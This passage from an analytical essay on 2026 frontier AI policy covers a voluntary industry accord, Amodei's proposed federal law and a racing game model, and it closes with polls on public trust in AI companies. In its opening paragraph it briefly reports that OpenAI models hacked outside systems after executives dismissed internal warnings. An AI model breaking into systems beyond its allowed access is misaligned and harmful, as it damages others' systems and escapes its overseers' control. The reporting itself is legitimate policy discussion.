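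The accord text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) leaves much to the companies' judgement. Companies are to implement "robust internal controls" and "empower an internal team". According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day the leaders signed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, an internal team is not enough, and the accord's value depends on how companies respond when the team objects.

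People who had wanted different things from the accord described it differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Companies had asked for help in slowing down together, and the government asked each of them to be careful. A voluntary accord may even be a setback for a company that wants rules to bind its rivals, because officials can cite it as a reason not to legislate.

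### Amodei's second essay

By November, Amodei was asking mainly for a federal law. In his second essay, he proposed five elements for it: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace for frontier AI more generally. He wanted the law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he didn't want compliance to shield companies from paying for harm they cause through carelessness.

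A law can change a company's choice even if rivals don't trust each other. If the government imposes a fine worth 2 on every company that races, then in the earlier case where a lead is worth a lot, racing brings 3 if the other company slows and 0 if it races. Slowing still brings 4 and 0 in those two cases, so a company never does worse by slowing, whatever it expects its rival to do. The fine works only on companies the law can reach, and only if the government can tell racing from ordinary progress.

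Amodei said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and hoped to "formalize" them over time. The most visible step was its decision to hold back new models and delay its next training run. This is more convincing to a rival than another essay would be, because Anthropic gave something up before anyone else had agreed to. But the pause is only six weeks, which a company that intends to race again in January could also accept.

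The second essay also left the status of the June proposal unclear. In June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause and expected to join one. In November, Amodei called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, while still arguing for a slower pace. He may have meant to rule out only a general halt at present. A rival deciding whether to propose a verified pause would still want to know whether Anthropic expects to agree.

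He did describe one way a company's example can influence rivals without any agreement. Many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise the practice to get the job, which would mislead the other company about how much it matters. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to exert this influence, which encourages others to race too. In his view even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate, so the influence does not justify the racing.

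Amodei responds to worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to keep its lead, such as restricting chip exports. He also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't slow anyone down, but it could give both governments some practice at telling each other the truth about AI, which they would need before either could believe the other had stopped.

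### Whether the public trusts companies' assurances

Voters matter to these plans because they can punish a company that breaks its word and press governments to act. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 59% of American adults and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The experts' answers make it hard to attribute the distrust to ignorance of the technology. Of the adults, 62% also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

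Two other polls had similar results. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, found that 82% of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI themselves. A 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University was slightly more favourable, with 31% of Americans trusting businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, up from 21% two years earlier. That question covered every business that uses AI, not just the few that build frontier models. All three polls predate the break-ins, pauses and accord of 2026, so they can't show how people judged those events.

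Low trust makes even sincere promises less credible to rivals, because people who expect a company to break its promise are less outraged when it does, which reduces the penalty for breaking it. But distrust may also make a law more popular, which would help a company that sincerely wants one.
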